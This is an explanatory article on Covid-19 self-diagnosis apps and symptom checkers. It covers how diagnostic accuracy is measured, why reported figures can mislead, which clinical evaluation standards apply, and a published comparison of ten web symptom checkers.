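# AI self-diagnosis apps for Covid-19: claimed accuracy and clinical test results

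## Covid-19 self-diagnosis apps and how the accuracy of a test is measured

Covid-19 self-diagnosis apps are phone and web tools that companies, universities and governments offered or announced during the pandemic to detect infection without a laboratory test. They analyzed typed symptoms, photos, X-ray images or recorded coughs. Many had a claimed accuracy above 90% that no independent clinical study supported, and several did much worse in later tests. The reliability of an accuracy figure depends on how it was calculated and whose data were used. The terms for judging these figures come from the standard evaluation of medical tests.

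### Why people wanted a test on a phone

The standard test in 2020 was PCR (polymerase chain reaction), in which a laboratory copies any viral genetic material on a swab until there is enough to detect. Results came slowly. *The State of the Nation* (Chwe, Quintana and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 52,329 Americans between July and September 2020. Those whose last nasal swab was in April had waited an average of 4.0 days for the result, and by September the wait was still 2.7 days. The wait was 6.2 days when counted from the decision to seek a test, and 8% of the September respondents had wanted a test but failed to get one. *Turnaround times* (Porter, Mash and Preiser, 2020) recorded a median wait of 4.5 days for the first positive tests at a public clinic in Cape Town, with a peak of 29 days in mid-May. Uganda, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo reported running out of testing supplies,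 according to *Improving testing capacity for COVID-19*.

The delays did more harm because infected people who felt well had little reason to stay at home or ask for a test. In *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021) used a simple model to estimate how much of the spread came from such people. They assumed that 30% of infected people never develop symptoms and that these people are 75% as infectious as the rest, so they account for about 24% of transmission. People who had not yet developed symptoms added another 35%. The total of 59% depends on those assumptions. A later review, *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, found that most models put the never-symptomatic share below 15%, though the share from people who had yet to develop symptoms was mostly above 40%.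 By either estimate, roughly half of the spread came from people whom a questionnaire about fever and cough would have classed as healthy, so software that might detect signs they could not feel, using sound or images, had an obvious appeal.

### The kinds of tool

The simplest tools were symptom checkers, websites or apps that ask users to type in their symptoms and return a likely cause, advice on where to seek care, or both. Such advice is a form of triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need care. It does not require a diagnosis, because someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness should go to an emergency department whatever the cause. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a public symptom checker that gave this kind of advice. Shah, Oyegun and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement With the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Coronavirus Self-Checker*,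 counted 16.7 million completed conversations in its first 13 months. Each conversation opened with a notice that the tool was not intended for diagnosis.

Other tools were supposed to detect the infection itself. Some used a photo of the user's face or eye, but more used recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting COVID-19*, a review of work up to August 2021, found 24 studies and 8 apps that used such recordings. Both kinds of tool were for the public, while X-ray tools were for doctors, who could photograph or upload a chest image and get a reading within minutes. This was attractive in places that had an X-ray machine but no quick access to PCR.

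Some of these tools followed fixed rules and others used trained models. In a rule-based tool, such as the CDC's decision tree, clinicians write out in advance which answers lead to which advice. To build a trained model, developers give a program many labelled examples, such as coughs paired with each person's test result, and adjust it automatically until its output matches the labels. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* (Naved and Luo, 2024) describes the strengths and weaknesses of each approach. Anyone can trace rule-based advice to the rule that produced it and correct that rule, but rules are laborious to write and no better than the doctors who wrote them. A trained model may pick up patterns that doctors have missed, but it is often hard to say why it gave a particular answer. Users could not always tell which kind of tool they were using. *Evaluation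 of Four Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Self-Diagnosis Apps on Three Diagnoses* (Ćirković, 2020) found no substantial public information about the algorithms in any of four well-known apps.

It also matters who takes the test. *COVID-19 Test Uses*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, defines diagnostic testing as looking for infection in a person when there is some reason to suspect it, such as a patient with a fever or a guest at an event where somebody later tested positive. Screening is looking for infection in people when there is no reason to suspect it, as when a school tests every returning student. Evidence that a test works for one use does not show that it works for the other. According to the FDA's *Screening for COVID-19*, when the agency has authorized a test only for suspected cases and the label has no warning about other people,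 this generally means that the maker supplied no evidence about other people. An app in a public store serves both uses, because people can download it whether or not they have reason to suspect infection.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Most trained models produce a score, and the developer picks a cut-off above which the app reports a positive result. Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive. If 100 infected people cough into the phone and 90 get a positive result, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative, so 10 false positives among 100 uninfected people give a specificity of 90%. Lowering the cut-off detects more infected people but also produces more false positives. A developer can reach any sensitivity, up to 100%, by accepting lower specificity, so neither number alone shows how accurate the test is.

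The ROC curve plots a model's sensitivity against its false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that the model scores a random infected person above a random uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At 0.8, the infected person gets the higher score in four out of five such pairs. The AUC is useful for comparing models without choosing a cut-off, but it does not give the error rates at the single cut-off an app uses to give its result.

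All of these counts depend on knowing who is infected. Studies determine this with a reference standard, usually PCR for Covid-19, and the choice of standard can raise or lower a tool's measured accuracy. An infected person may have clear lungs, so a program that reads X-rays will miss some people who test positive by PCR. The same program will look more accurate in a study that defines cases by a radiologist's reading of the image.

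When a press release or paper reports "accuracy" without defining it, the word usually means the share of all results that were correct, for infected and uninfected people combined. This figure doesn't distinguish missed infections from false positives, and it depends on the proportion of infected people in the study. If 1% of a group is infected, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects no infections. If 90% of a study's recordings come from Covid-19 patients, a program that calls everyone infected is 90% accurate.

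Accuracy was nonetheless the measure most often reported. *Mobile Apps for COVID-19 Detection and Diagnosis for Future Pandemic Control* (Gheisari, Ghaderzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies. A few covered contact tracing or swab-reading devices, and most of the rest covered symptoms, coughs and scans. In the review's tables, 15 of the 42 entries have an accuracy percentage, 25 have no result, and none has a percentage for sensitivity or specificity. The review gives an accuracy range of 91% to 99.6% for deep learning (neural networks with many layers), although its own table lists deep learning studies at 79% and 83%.

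### What a positive result means

A test's positive predictive value is the share of its positive results that are correct, which is what a person who has just tested positive wants to know. People readily confuse it with sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates the mistake with a blood test for prostate cancer that has a sensitivity of about 86%. The positive predictive value also depends on specificity and on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease, so the test's sensitivity alone does not show that a positive result almost certainly means cancer.

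As a hypothetical example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on two groups of 10,000 people, one in which 1% are infected and another in which 30% are.

| | 1% prevalence | 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 100 | 3,000 |
| True positives | 90 | 2,700 |
| Missed infections | 10 | 300 |
| Uninfected people | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| False positives | 990 | 700 |
| Positive results that are right | 8% | 79% |
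| Negative results that are right | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

At 1% prevalence, false positives outnumber true positives by eleven to one, even though the test is no worse. There are so many more uninfected people that the tenth of them who test positive outnumber the nine tenths of infected people who do. Accuracy is 90% in both columns, so it does not reflect this difference. The second-to-last row, where a negative result is right 99.9% of the time, is also less impressive than it looks, because 99% of these people were uninfected before they took the test.

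In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate gives the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and a positive result multiplies the odds of infection by this ratio. At 1% prevalence, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. At 30% prevalence, odds of 30 to 70 become 270 to 70, a probability of 79%. At 1% prevalence and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to be about 99.1% for even half of the positive results to be correct.

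The same arithmetic applies to laboratory-made tests. In November 2020 the FDA wrote to laboratories and health workers about false positives from antigen tests, the rapid tests that look for viral proteins. RAPS (2020), a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA gave the example of a test with 98% specificity whose positive results are correct 80% of the time when prevalence is 10%.

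### Why hospital results do not carry over to the public

The calculations so far have kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed, but in practice they tend to change too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why. Most illness is a matter of degree, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between ill and well. Hospital patients are mostly far from that line. When the test is used in the general population, more of the infected have mild disease, so sensitivity typically falls. Specificity typically rises, because more of the uninfected are clearly well.

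The rise in specificity is not certain, however, because it depends on the original study's comparison group. Conditions that resemble Covid-19 can produce false positives, and a study that compares Covid-19 patients with healthy volunteers includes few people with such conditions. Gheisari and colleagues count 25 of their 42 studies as trying to distinguish Covid-19 patients from healthy people, and only 12 as trying to distinguish Covid-19 from other diseases. Someone at home with a cough mostly needs to distinguish Covid-19 from a cold or flu, which is harder.

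Usher-Smith and colleagues show how much this can matter with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and finds sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A second study, in the general population, finds 72% and 92%. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% prevalence would calculate that 78% of positive results are correct using the first study's figures, but 50% using the second's. Relying on the first study would therefore make the doctor far too optimistic, even after correcting for prevalence. It is less certain how often this happens with real tests. A review of 23 meta-analyses, cited in the same article, found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one in three. No formula predicts how much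 a new app's accuracy will change, so somebody has to test it on the people who will use it.

### New data, confounders and shortcuts

Trained models can also fail on data from a new source. Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the finished model on it, which is called internal validation. External validation uses data from a different source, such as another hospital. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did both with chest X-ray models that they built to resemble several published ones. The 408 Covid-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, while the more than 112,000 images without Covid-19 came from a single US hospital. The models did very well on held-back images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the region of Valencia in Spain.

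The source of the image was a confounder, a factor linked to both infection status and the image. Every positive image came from one collection and every negative image from the other, so a model could use any difference between the collections to tell positive images from negative ones. A feature that predicts the label in the study data but is not a sign of disease is called a shortcut. One shortcut was the small letter that radiographers place on a film to mark left or right, which differed in style between the two collections. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the models' estimates of infection shifted with the markers, by more than when the researchers swapped random patches of the same size. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that an image's contrast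 and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also serve as shortcuts. Audio models can have the same problem if infected people record their coughs on a ward and healthy people record theirs at home, because a model can learn to separate the two groups by the sound of the room.

Requiring external validation would have caught much of this, but not all of it. The networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in both data sets. If men made up more of the infected than of the uninfected in both places, a model could use sex as a clue and keep part of its score at the new hospital without using any signs of disease in the lungs. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of Covid-19.

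## What clinical evaluation standards require of a diagnostic app

The developer of a diagnostic app has to show more than a high score on held-back data. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, covers software with a medical purpose. It divides clinical evaluation into three parts: a valid link between the software's output and the condition, correct processing of the input, and evidence that the output serves its purpose in the people it is meant for. The document is not a regulation, and each country decides how much of it to adopt. The FDA issued it as non-binding US guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it in January 2026, according to McCarty's *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026). The guidance was therefore in effect in the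 United States throughout the pandemic.

### The three parts applied to a cough app

A hypothetical app records a user's cough and reports either "Covid-19 likely" or "Covid-19 unlikely". Its maker intends it for adults at home who have developed a new cough.

IMDRF calls the link between output and condition a valid clinical association. For the cough app, the maker needs evidence that Covid-19 changes the sound of a cough in a way that flu, asthma and the common cold do not. The association between viral genetic material on a swab and infection is well established, because doctors accept it and many studies support it. A link between infection and the sound of a cough is novel, IMDRF's term for software with new inputs, algorithms, users or uses. The maker can cite published research or do new research. A high AUC alone is weak evidence of a link, because it may come from shortcuts like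 those DeGrave and colleagues found in X-ray models.

Analytical validation checks that the software processes its input correctly. The same recording should always give the same result, and two coughs from one person a minute apart should usually agree. The app should work as well on a cheap phone as on the developer's own, and it should reject a laugh or a slammed door instead of classifying it. The FDA's *Template for Developers of Molecular and Antigen Diagnostic COVID-19 Tests* similarly recommends that makers of home tests that include a phone app define the minimum phone specifications and check the software on every operating system that meets them. An app can pass all of these checks and still be useless for diagnosis, for example if it measures the pitch of a cough perfectly but pitch has nothing to do with infection.

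The third part, clinical validation, requires testing the app in its target population and for its intended use. According to IMDRF, the maker can rely on earlier studies of the same use, rely on studies of a different use if it can justify the extrapolation, or collect new data. A study in which nurses recorded hospital patients would cover a different use, since the app's users are at home, mostly have milder illness and hold the phone themselves. With a novel association and no earlier studies of home users, the maker has little choice but to run a new study.

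The amount of evidence should match the risk. IMDRF sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest) to IV, according to how serious the condition is and how much the output influences care. Software that diagnoses a serious condition falls into category III, while software that only informs decisions about the same condition falls into category I. A maker without enough evidence for the intended use can change it to one the evidence supports, for instance by offering the cough app as a diary for a doctor to review. After launch, the maker should continue the evaluation by collecting complaints and performance data from real use.

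### How to run a sound accuracy study

The FDA published templates describing the evidence that makers of Covid-19 tests should submit for an emergency use authorization, the temporary US permission to market an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency. The templates cover tests that use swab and saliva samples, but most of their advice on study design would also suit a cough app.

Before collecting any data, the researchers write a protocol that sets who can take part, how many people the study needs, which measures count as the result and how to handle unclear recordings. They should also decide what to do when the app and the PCR test disagree. The FDA's *Template for Developers of Antigen Tests* (October 2021) recommends running a second PCR test on those samples but leaving its results out of the sensitivity and specificity figures. It excludes them because retesting only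 the disagreements can turn an app's errors into successes but never the reverse.

Next, the researchers enrol everyone who meets the criteria, in order of arrival. Consecutive enrolment prevents them from choosing clear-cut cases, which would bring back the spectrum effect that Usher-Smith and colleagues described. In its home-test template, the FDA recommends continuing until the study has at least 30 infected and 30 uninfected participants, which takes about 300 people if 10% of arrivals are infected. The agency warns that recruiting over the internet, especially for money, can "drastically bias" who takes part. It also advises against using a rapid antigen test to find infected volunteers faster, because such tests pick out people with a lot of virus, who are the easiest for another antigen test to detect. For an app, the equivalent mistake would be to recruit people with an obvious cough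 when the app is meant for anyone.

Every participant then needs a PCR test, ideally at the same visit as the recording. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants are infected and the app detects 60 of them. If the researchers give PCR tests only to people with a positive app result, they will find those 60 infections and miss the other 40, so sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 60%. Asking participants to report earlier test results also causes problems, because some will have been tested weeks before the recording and others not at all.

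Blinding means keeping the result of one test from the people who carry out the other. A participant who knows she is infected may cough harder into the phone, and a researcher who knows it may ask her to repeat a recording that sounds too healthy. An app study can easily prevent this by making all the recordings before any PCR results come back. Laboratory staff should not know the app's results either.

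The developer must also finalize the software and its cut-off before the study starts. Suppose the app detects 42 of 50 infected participants, and another three score just below the cut-off. The developer could then raise sensitivity from 84% to 90% by lowering the cut-off slightly. That gain may be due to chance, in which case it will disappear with the next group of users, and the change may also have reduced specificity.

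In an evaluation, ordinary users should operate the app with only the instructions they would get at home. For an unfamiliar home test, the FDA recommends first watching at least 30 people without medical or laboratory training go through the whole process. Ideally, an outside team should collect the data and calculate the results, because a developer has a financial interest in the outcome and many small opportunities to influence it. The FDA lets makers run the study themselves, but it asks for the protocol and each participant's data, which lets its staff check the calculations.

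An outside study can still be confounded if, for example, the infected participants are older than the uninfected ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two groups on characteristics such as age, as the UK government's study of cough and voice classifiers did.

### How many infected participants are enough

A sensitivity figure is an estimate from a sample, and its confidence interval indicates how far chance alone might have moved it. A common approximation for the 95% interval is

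sensitivity ± 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of infected participants).

If the cough app detects 45 of 50 infected participants, its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 98%. If it detects 450 of 500, the sensitivity is the same but the interval narrows to 87% to 93%. Ten times as many infected participants make the interval only about three times narrower, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. This approximation somewhat overstates the precision of small samples. Wilson's method, which handles them better, gives 79% to 96% for 50 participants and 87% to 92% for 500.

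Only infected participants help narrow the confidence interval for sensitivity, so a large study can still estimate sensitivity imprecisely. Innolitics' *K251595* (2025), a summary of a home antigen test that the FDA cleared, reports a study of 1,116 people and a sensitivity of 86.7%, with an interval from 79.4% to 91.6%. An interval that wide corresponds to only about 120 infected people. The interval for specificity, which is based on the roughly 1,000 uninfected participants, was 99.6% to 100%.

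The FDA's minimum of 30 infected participants is small by this measure. If a test detects 24 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval by Wilson's method is 63% to 90%. With 30 uninfected participants, a single false positive would reduce specificity to 96.7%. The agency had to weigh this uncertainty against the need for tests during an emergency, and it had good reasons to expect an antigen test to work. A cough app that relies on a novel association between cough sounds and infection would need a larger study to be equally convincing.

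### Guidelines for reporting and for appraisal

Readers can judge a study only if its authors describe what they did. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* describes reporting guidelines as recommendations for writing up research clearly. STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) applies to studies that compare a test with a reference standard. Under STARD, authors should define both tests, give the time between them and include a diagram showing how many participants entered the study, dropped out and received each result. In a cough study, the diagram would show whether the researchers had discarded hundreds of difficult recordings.

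*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 plan for an AI version of the STARD guideline, argued that most studies of diagnostic algorithms were hard to appraise and compare because they had been published without a guideline suited to AI. The finished version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues), came out in September 2025, long after developers had launched or abandoned most of the Covid-19 apps.

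*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers both building and testing a model. It replaced a 2015 checklist that had mainly addressed older statistical methods. Collins and colleagues count at least 731 studies of Covid-19 prediction models in the first year of the pandemic, and they cite reviews which found that studies of prediction models often used poor methods and left out key details. Their 27 items apply to any model that estimates the probability of a disease or a future event, whether it uses regression or machine learning. Machine learning researchers sometimes use "validation data" for the data on which they tune a model and sometimes for the data on which they test it, so a reader cannot tell from the term whether a test was independent. Collins and colleagues use "evaluation data" for the second meaning and specify that no participant may appear in both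 the training and the evaluation data. If recordings of one person's coughs appear in both sets, the model may recognize the voice.

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for a later stage, when clinicians first use an AI system with real patients on a small scale. It covers accuracy, safety and human factors, such as whether users understand the output.

Reviewers use appraisal tools to judge whether a study's design is likely to have distorted its results. The usual tool for test accuracy studies is QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), which covers the choice of patients, the conduct of the test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of participants. For prediction models there is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), an update of a 2019 tool. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*,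 a review that used PROBAST+AI, describes 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation, in four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. In the evaluation part, an answer of "no" or "probably no" points to a high risk of bias in that domain. Reviewers also rate how well the study's participants, predictors and outcome fit the question they want to answer.

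| Guideline | Purpose | Type of study |
|---|---|---|
| STARD, STARD-AI | Reporting | Accuracy of a test against a reference standard |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting | Development or evaluation of a prediction model |
| DECIDE-AI | Reporting | Early use of an AI system in care |
| QUADAS | Appraisal | Accuracy of a test against a reference standard |
| PROBAST+AI | Appraisal | Development or evaluation of a prediction model |

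A cough app can fall under several of these, since it is both a prediction model and a diagnostic test.

Following a reporting guideline does not prove that a tool works. A team that recorded its infected participants on a ward and its healthy ones at home could report this openly and satisfy every item on a checklist, but a reviewer should still rate the study at high risk of bias. A low risk of bias does not mean that the tool is good, either. An excellent study may find that an app detects only 55% of infections, and the low risk of bias is a reason to believe that figure. A company's announcement that its study "followed" a guideline therefore gives readers little information about accuracy.

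### Minimum performance for Covid-19 tests

During the pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the FDA published minimum accuracy figures for Covid-19 tests that detect the virus in a sample from the body. WHO's target product profile (*TPP*), which describes the features a new product should have, is for point-of-care tests, which health workers can do outside a laboratory. Health workers would test swabs, nasal washes or sputum from suspected cases and their close contacts where PCR was unavailable or too slow to be useful. The profile sets a minimum sensitivity of 80% and a minimum specificity of 97%, with a result within 40 minutes. The preferred sensitivity is at least 90%.

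The FDA's figures for home tests apply to molecular tests, which detect the virus's genetic material, and to antigen tests. Its template uses positive and negative percent agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity because the tests are compared with another test that may itself be wrong. The FDA recommends a positive agreement of at least 80% and a negative agreement of at least 98%. For a non-prescription test meant for people with or without symptoms, the maker has to show 80% positive agreement in a study that includes both groups. If positive agreement is below 95%, a negative result counts only as presumptive. These figures are looser than those of July 2020, when the agency recommended 90% and 99% for non-prescription tests, according to MLO's *FDA posts template on COVID-19 tests performed outside healthcare settings*. The separate template for antigen tests done by laboratories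 and health workers also has a minimum sensitivity of 80%.

The table applies these minimums to the two prevalences from the earlier example and repeats that example's hypothetical test for comparison.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that are right at 1% prevalence | At 30% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO minimum, point-of-care tests | 80% | 97% | 21% | 92% |
| FDA, home tests | 80% | 98% | 29% | 94% |
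| FDA, non-prescription tests, July 2020 | 90% | 99% | 48% | 97% |
| Hypothetical test | 90% | 90% | 8% | 79% |

The hypothetical test meets every sensitivity minimum in the table but fails every specificity minimum. An app with "90% accuracy" could easily do the same. Both bodies accepted quick tests that miss up to a fifth of infections but allowed very few false positives.

Neither body set these figures for software that analyzes coughs or photos, so an app that met them would not automatically have qualified for anything. They are still a reasonable benchmark, because people who use an app, like people who take a swab test, want to know whether they have Covid-19.

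The FDA also accepted repeated testing as a way to compensate for low sensitivity. In a letter about antigen tests, the FDA explained that repeat testing improves the chance of finding the virus in time for a person to contain its spread. The amount of virus often rises in the first days of infection, so a person who tests negative on Monday may test positive on Wednesday. If each test detected 60% of infections and the errors were independent, two tests would detect 84%. A cough app might gain much less, because if it missed someone whose cough Covid-19 had not changed, it could well miss them again two days later. Repetition also increases false positives. Two independent tests with 98% specificity have a combined specificity of 96%.

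### Why an accurate test may not help

IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output as one with a positive effect on the health of a person or a population. Even an accurate result has this effect only if someone acts on it. The FDA recommends that makers of unfamiliar home tests study whether users can interpret a positive, negative or invalid result and carry out the next step, and it asks for instructions that a 12- or 13-year-old could read. A user who understands a positive result may still go to work because he cannot afford to stay at home, in which case the test prevents no infections.

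People can also cause harm by acting on a wrong result. An infected person with a false negative may visit an elderly relative she would otherwise have avoided. The UK government's *TPP Point of Care SARS CoV 2 Detection Tests* describes how a false positive could lead a hospital to move an uninfected patient to a Covid-19 ward, where he may catch the disease. Confirming results with a slower laboratory test can prevent some of this harm, but it requires laboratory capacity, and the apps were attractive because that capacity was short.

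The result also has to be useful given what the user already knows. Suppose a man has a fever and a cough, his wife tested positive yesterday, and his chance of infection is 60%. If the app has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result raises that chance to 93%, and a negative result lowers it to 14%, which is still too high for him to go back to the office. If the sensible advice is to stay at home and get a PCR test in either case, the result doesn't help him decide what to do, even though the app is fairly accurate.

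An app may appear accurate by detecting something users could have reported themselves. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are infected, and that 80 of the infected and 90 of the uninfected have a fever. An app that gives a positive result to everyone with a fever and no one else has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but a thermometer would do just as well. The app would call all 170 people with a fever positive, so it could not help them tell Covid-19 from flu. Researchers can detect this problem by comparing the app with a simple model that uses only age and symptoms, and by reporting accuracy separately for people with similar symptoms.

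A randomized trial would provide the most direct evidence of benefit. Researchers would give the app to some people and the usual advice to others, then compare how soon infected people isolate and how many others they infect. Such a trial is slow and expensive, and it makes little sense before an accuracy study has shown that the app can detect the infection.

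## Online symptom checkers

Symptom checkers existed for years before Covid-19, but the pandemic brought them many new users. *Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Online Symptom Checkers* (Riboli-Sasco, El-Osta and colleagues, 2023) reports that the British health service's NHS 111 online had 2 million contacts in 2019 and 7.5 million visits in the first ten months of 2020. Much of the evidence on how well these tools work comes from written cases, short descriptions of patients that researchers type into a checker to see what it returns.

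### From answers to a result

Singapore's national Covid-19 checker was a rule-based tool on a single web page, with six inputs and three possible results. Users with any degree of breathlessness were advised to go to an emergency department. Those who were over 65, had any existing health condition or had been ill for more than four days were advised to see a doctor. Everyone else could stay at home.

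A probabilistic checker starts from how common each disease is and adjusts the probabilities with every answer. Suppose that 10% of people with a new cough have Covid-19, and that 60% of them have lost their sense of smell, compared with 20% of the others. Because the loss is three times as common among infected people, reporting it raises a user's odds of having Covid-19 from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. A second symptom with the same ratio would raise the probability to 50%, but only if the two symptoms occur independently. People who cannot smell usually have trouble tasting too, so counting both as separate evidence would exaggerate the risk. A Bayesian network, which stores the links between diseases and symptoms, can allow for this. Ada, a checker with 11 million users, uses one, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* (Fraser,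 Cohan and colleagues, 2022).

A symptom checker can be good at identifying Covid-19 but bad at triage, which means deciding who needs care and how urgently, or the reverse. Triage does not require a diagnosis, so a checker that mistakes flu for Covid-19 may still give the right advice. A woman who is breathless at rest needs a doctor urgently, so a checker that advises her to isolate at home is giving her bad advice, even if it correctly tells her that she probably has Covid-19.

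Diagnosis and triage also need different reference standards. Researchers can compare a diagnosis with a PCR result, but for triage they must rely on clinicians' judgement of how urgent a case is. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) argues that triage matters more, partly because doctors themselves need laboratory tests or scans to diagnose many conditions. The task a maker claims its product performs also affects how regulators classify it.

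### Ten checkers compared on 460 cases

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Web-Based COVID-19 Symptom Checkers* (Munsch, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared how well ten symptom checkers could identify Covid-19. All the authors worked for Symptoma, which came first.

The team searched Google in April 2020 and included every free Covid-19 checker it found. Three doctors took 50 Covid-19 cases from the medical literature. The 410 controls were cases of other diseases from the *British Medical Journal*, and each patient had at least one symptom that WHO had linked to Covid-19. These controls made the test harder and more realistic than healthy volunteers would have. Most checkers gave their results in words, which the researchers sorted into high, medium and low risk.

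Munsch and colleagues plotted sensitivity and specificity in a chart and summarized each checker with two scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the checker's results and the truth, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. The team calculated both from 3,000 random samples of 50 Covid-19 cases and 50 controls. When the groups are the same size, the two scores depend only on sensitivity (s) and the false alarm rate (f):

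F1 = 2s / (1 + s + f)

MCC = (s − f) / √((s + f) × (2 − s − f))

Solving these equations gives the approximate sensitivities and specificities in the table. Only "high risk" counts as a positive result, except in the last column.

| Checker | F1 | MCC | Sensitivity (approx.) | Specificity (approx.) | F1 if medium risk also counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoma | 0.92 | 0.85 | 90% | 95% | 0.91 |
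| Infermedica | 0.80 | 0.61 | 80% | 85% | 0.80 |
| CDC | 0.71 | 0.30 | over 80% | under 45% | 0.71 |
| Babylon | 0.70 | 0.29 | over 80% | under 45% | 0.70 |
| Cleveland Clinic | 0.40 | 0.07 | 30% | 75% | 0.76 |
| Providence | 0.40 | 0.05 | 30% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Apple | 0.29 | −0.10 | 20% | 70% | 0.70 |
| Docyet | 0.27 | 0.29 | 15% | nearly 100% | 0.27 |
| Ada | 0.24 | 0.27 | 15% | nearly 100% | 0.42 |
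| Your.MD | 0.24 | 0.27 | 15% | nearly 100% | 0.72 |

F1 can be misleading here. A program that classified all 100 people in a sample as infected would have an F1 of 0.67, so the CDC tool's 0.71 is only slightly better. Such checkers returned a positive result for almost anyone with a fever or a cough. Lowering the cut-off for Apple's tool so that medium risk also counts as positive raises its sensitivity from about 20% to around 90% or higher, but reduces its specificity from about 70% to under a third.

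The checkers with nearly perfect specificity reported a high risk only if the user gave a very specific answer, such as having had close contact with an infected person. All the controls fell ill before the outbreak, so none of them could have reported such a contact. In real use, many people with a cold will have met someone with Covid-19 without catching it, so these checkers would produce more false positives than the study suggests. Munsch and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also wrote two checkers, each a few lines of code that compared a patient's symptoms with WHO's figures on how often each symptom occurs in Covid-19. One of them had an F1 score of 0.79, higher than eight of the ten public tools.

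Symptoma's lead may be due more to the test's design than to its algorithm. Symptoma accepts free text, whereas the others ask a fixed list of questions and so missed any detail that did not fit one. *A benchmark of online COVID-19 symptom checkers* (2020), the study's preprint, also tested Symptoma with only the inputs that each rival accepted. For Your.MD, these were fever, dry cough, shortness of breath and contact with a confirmed case. Under these limits, and with only high risk counted as positive, Symptoma still beat the tools from Apple and Cleveland Clinic but was statistically similar to six others. The Covid-19 cases listed 8.4 symptoms on average, so a person at home who types "cough and tired" would give Symptoma much less information than it had in the main test.

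The researchers took some precautions against favouring their own product. The doctors who extracted the symptoms did not know how Symptoma would respond to them, and nobody could change the lists afterwards. However, the same team decided which wording counted as high risk and which words in a case matched a rival's questions. With only 50 infected patients, even the best tools' sensitivities are uncertain by several percentage points either way. An independent group would have to repeat the comparison before anyone could rely on the ranking.

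Even if Symptoma's figures held up in ordinary use, a positive result would often be wrong. If 5% of users had Covid-19, about half of the positive results from a checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be wrong.

### National checkers and who should see a doctor

Governments mostly used symptom checkers for triage. *A Digital-First Health Care Approach to Managing Pandemics*, a review of self-triage tools, found only one study that had examined the quality of their advice. In that study, researchers wrote 52 cases and entered each one into the national Covid-19 checkers of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. Every case involved a fever with a cough or breathlessness. The patients differed in age and in how long they had been ill, and some had high blood pressure or had recently had chemotherapy. The illnesses ranged in severity from a possible cold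 to possible pneumonia, sepsis and critical Covid-19.

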